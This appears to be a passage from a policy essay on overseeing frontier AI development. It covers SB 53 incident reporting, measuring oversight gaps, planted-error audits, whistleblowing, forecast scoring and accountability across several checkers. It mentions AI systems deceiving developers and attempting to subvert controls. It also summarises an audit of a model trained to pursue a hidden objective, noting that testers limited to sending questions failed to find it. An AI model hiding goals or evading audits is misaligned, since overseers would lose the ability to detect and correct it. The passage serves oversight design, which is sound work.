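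California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, though the law has a separate category for models that deceive their developers. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, but regulators most need to learn from incidents like it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed. The attack may have changed OpenAI's position more than earlier arguments did.

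*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies measure the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. It also recommends that they count attempts by AI systems to subvert controls and review how well their oversight worked. Governments would collect some of the figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would keep a company from looking more dangerous than its competitors just because it reported more honestly, but they would also hide which company was careless. A regulator should therefore see each company's figures even if the public doesn't.

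Companies can also measure how well oversight works by planting errors. If reviewers find 70 of 100 deliberate flaws in AI-written code, they probably catch about 70% of similar accidental ones. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a similar test by training a model to pursue a hidden aim. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the aim. Those three could examine its weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it questions, which suggests that restricting testers' access makes them much less useful. Tests like this give a rough estimate of d, the fraction of harmful models that testers catch, but they can't show how often testers would miss a problem that nobody had thought of planting.

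Employees already know about some of their company's mistakes. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the securities regulator 7%. In health care, where whistleblowers could collect a share of the money the government recovered, employees exposed 41% of the frauds.

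SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Anthropic has a rule against retaliation and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its policy. An internal channel helps little when managers already know about the problem, as OpenAI's reportedly did before the Hugging Face attack. Protection should also cover what staff tell approved outside evaluators, an issue in OpenAI's dismissals. Some reports will be mistaken and some will contain secrets, so it makes sense to send them first to a body that can check them in private.

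### Keeping score

When decision-makers make predictions that can be scored, others can learn over time how much to trust them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* contains something close to such a prediction. In February the company said it had "moderate confidence" that by January 1, 2027, it could build an internal method for getting around its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that was at least as good as all its outside bug hunters combined. On October 6 it announced that it had succeeded. This is better than a vague promise, but "moderate" could mean 60% or 80%, and the Brier score would be four times as bad at 60% as at 80%. Anthropic also chose the goal and judged the result itself.

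A regulator could ask developers, evaluators and its own staff to put a probability on the same events before each release, such as a serious incident within 90 days. It could then multiply each forecaster's weight in later decisions by the probability they had given to what happened, and rescale the weights to total 100%. Suppose two evaluators start with equal weights, and one puts the chance of an incident at 20% and the other at 5%. The first evaluator's weight would rise to 80% after an incident and fall to 46% if there were none. The more worried evaluator therefore loses only a little influence after each release without an incident, which is sensible when incidents are rare.

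A blocked model can't cause an incident, so a regulator's track record won't show whether blocking it was right. The regulator could partly solve this by continuing to test some blocked models in a sealed environment.

### Too many checks

Each extra check blocks more safe models and makes it more likely that nobody reaches a decision. Deadlines prevent such stalling, but the law then has to specify what happens when one passes without a decision. Silence could count as approval for a product that its maker can easily withdraw, but it should count as refusal for a release that nobody can reverse. The testing body also needs enough staff to keep refusals by default rare.

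Having several checkers can also make it hard to tell who made a mistake. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". After a bad release, the developer could blame the evaluator's report, the evaluator could blame its limited access, and the regulator could blame the other two. A simple remedy is to require each to sign a different statement. The developer would confirm that it had handed over all its test results, the evaluator would list what it had tested and what it couldn't, and one named official would accept the remaining risk.
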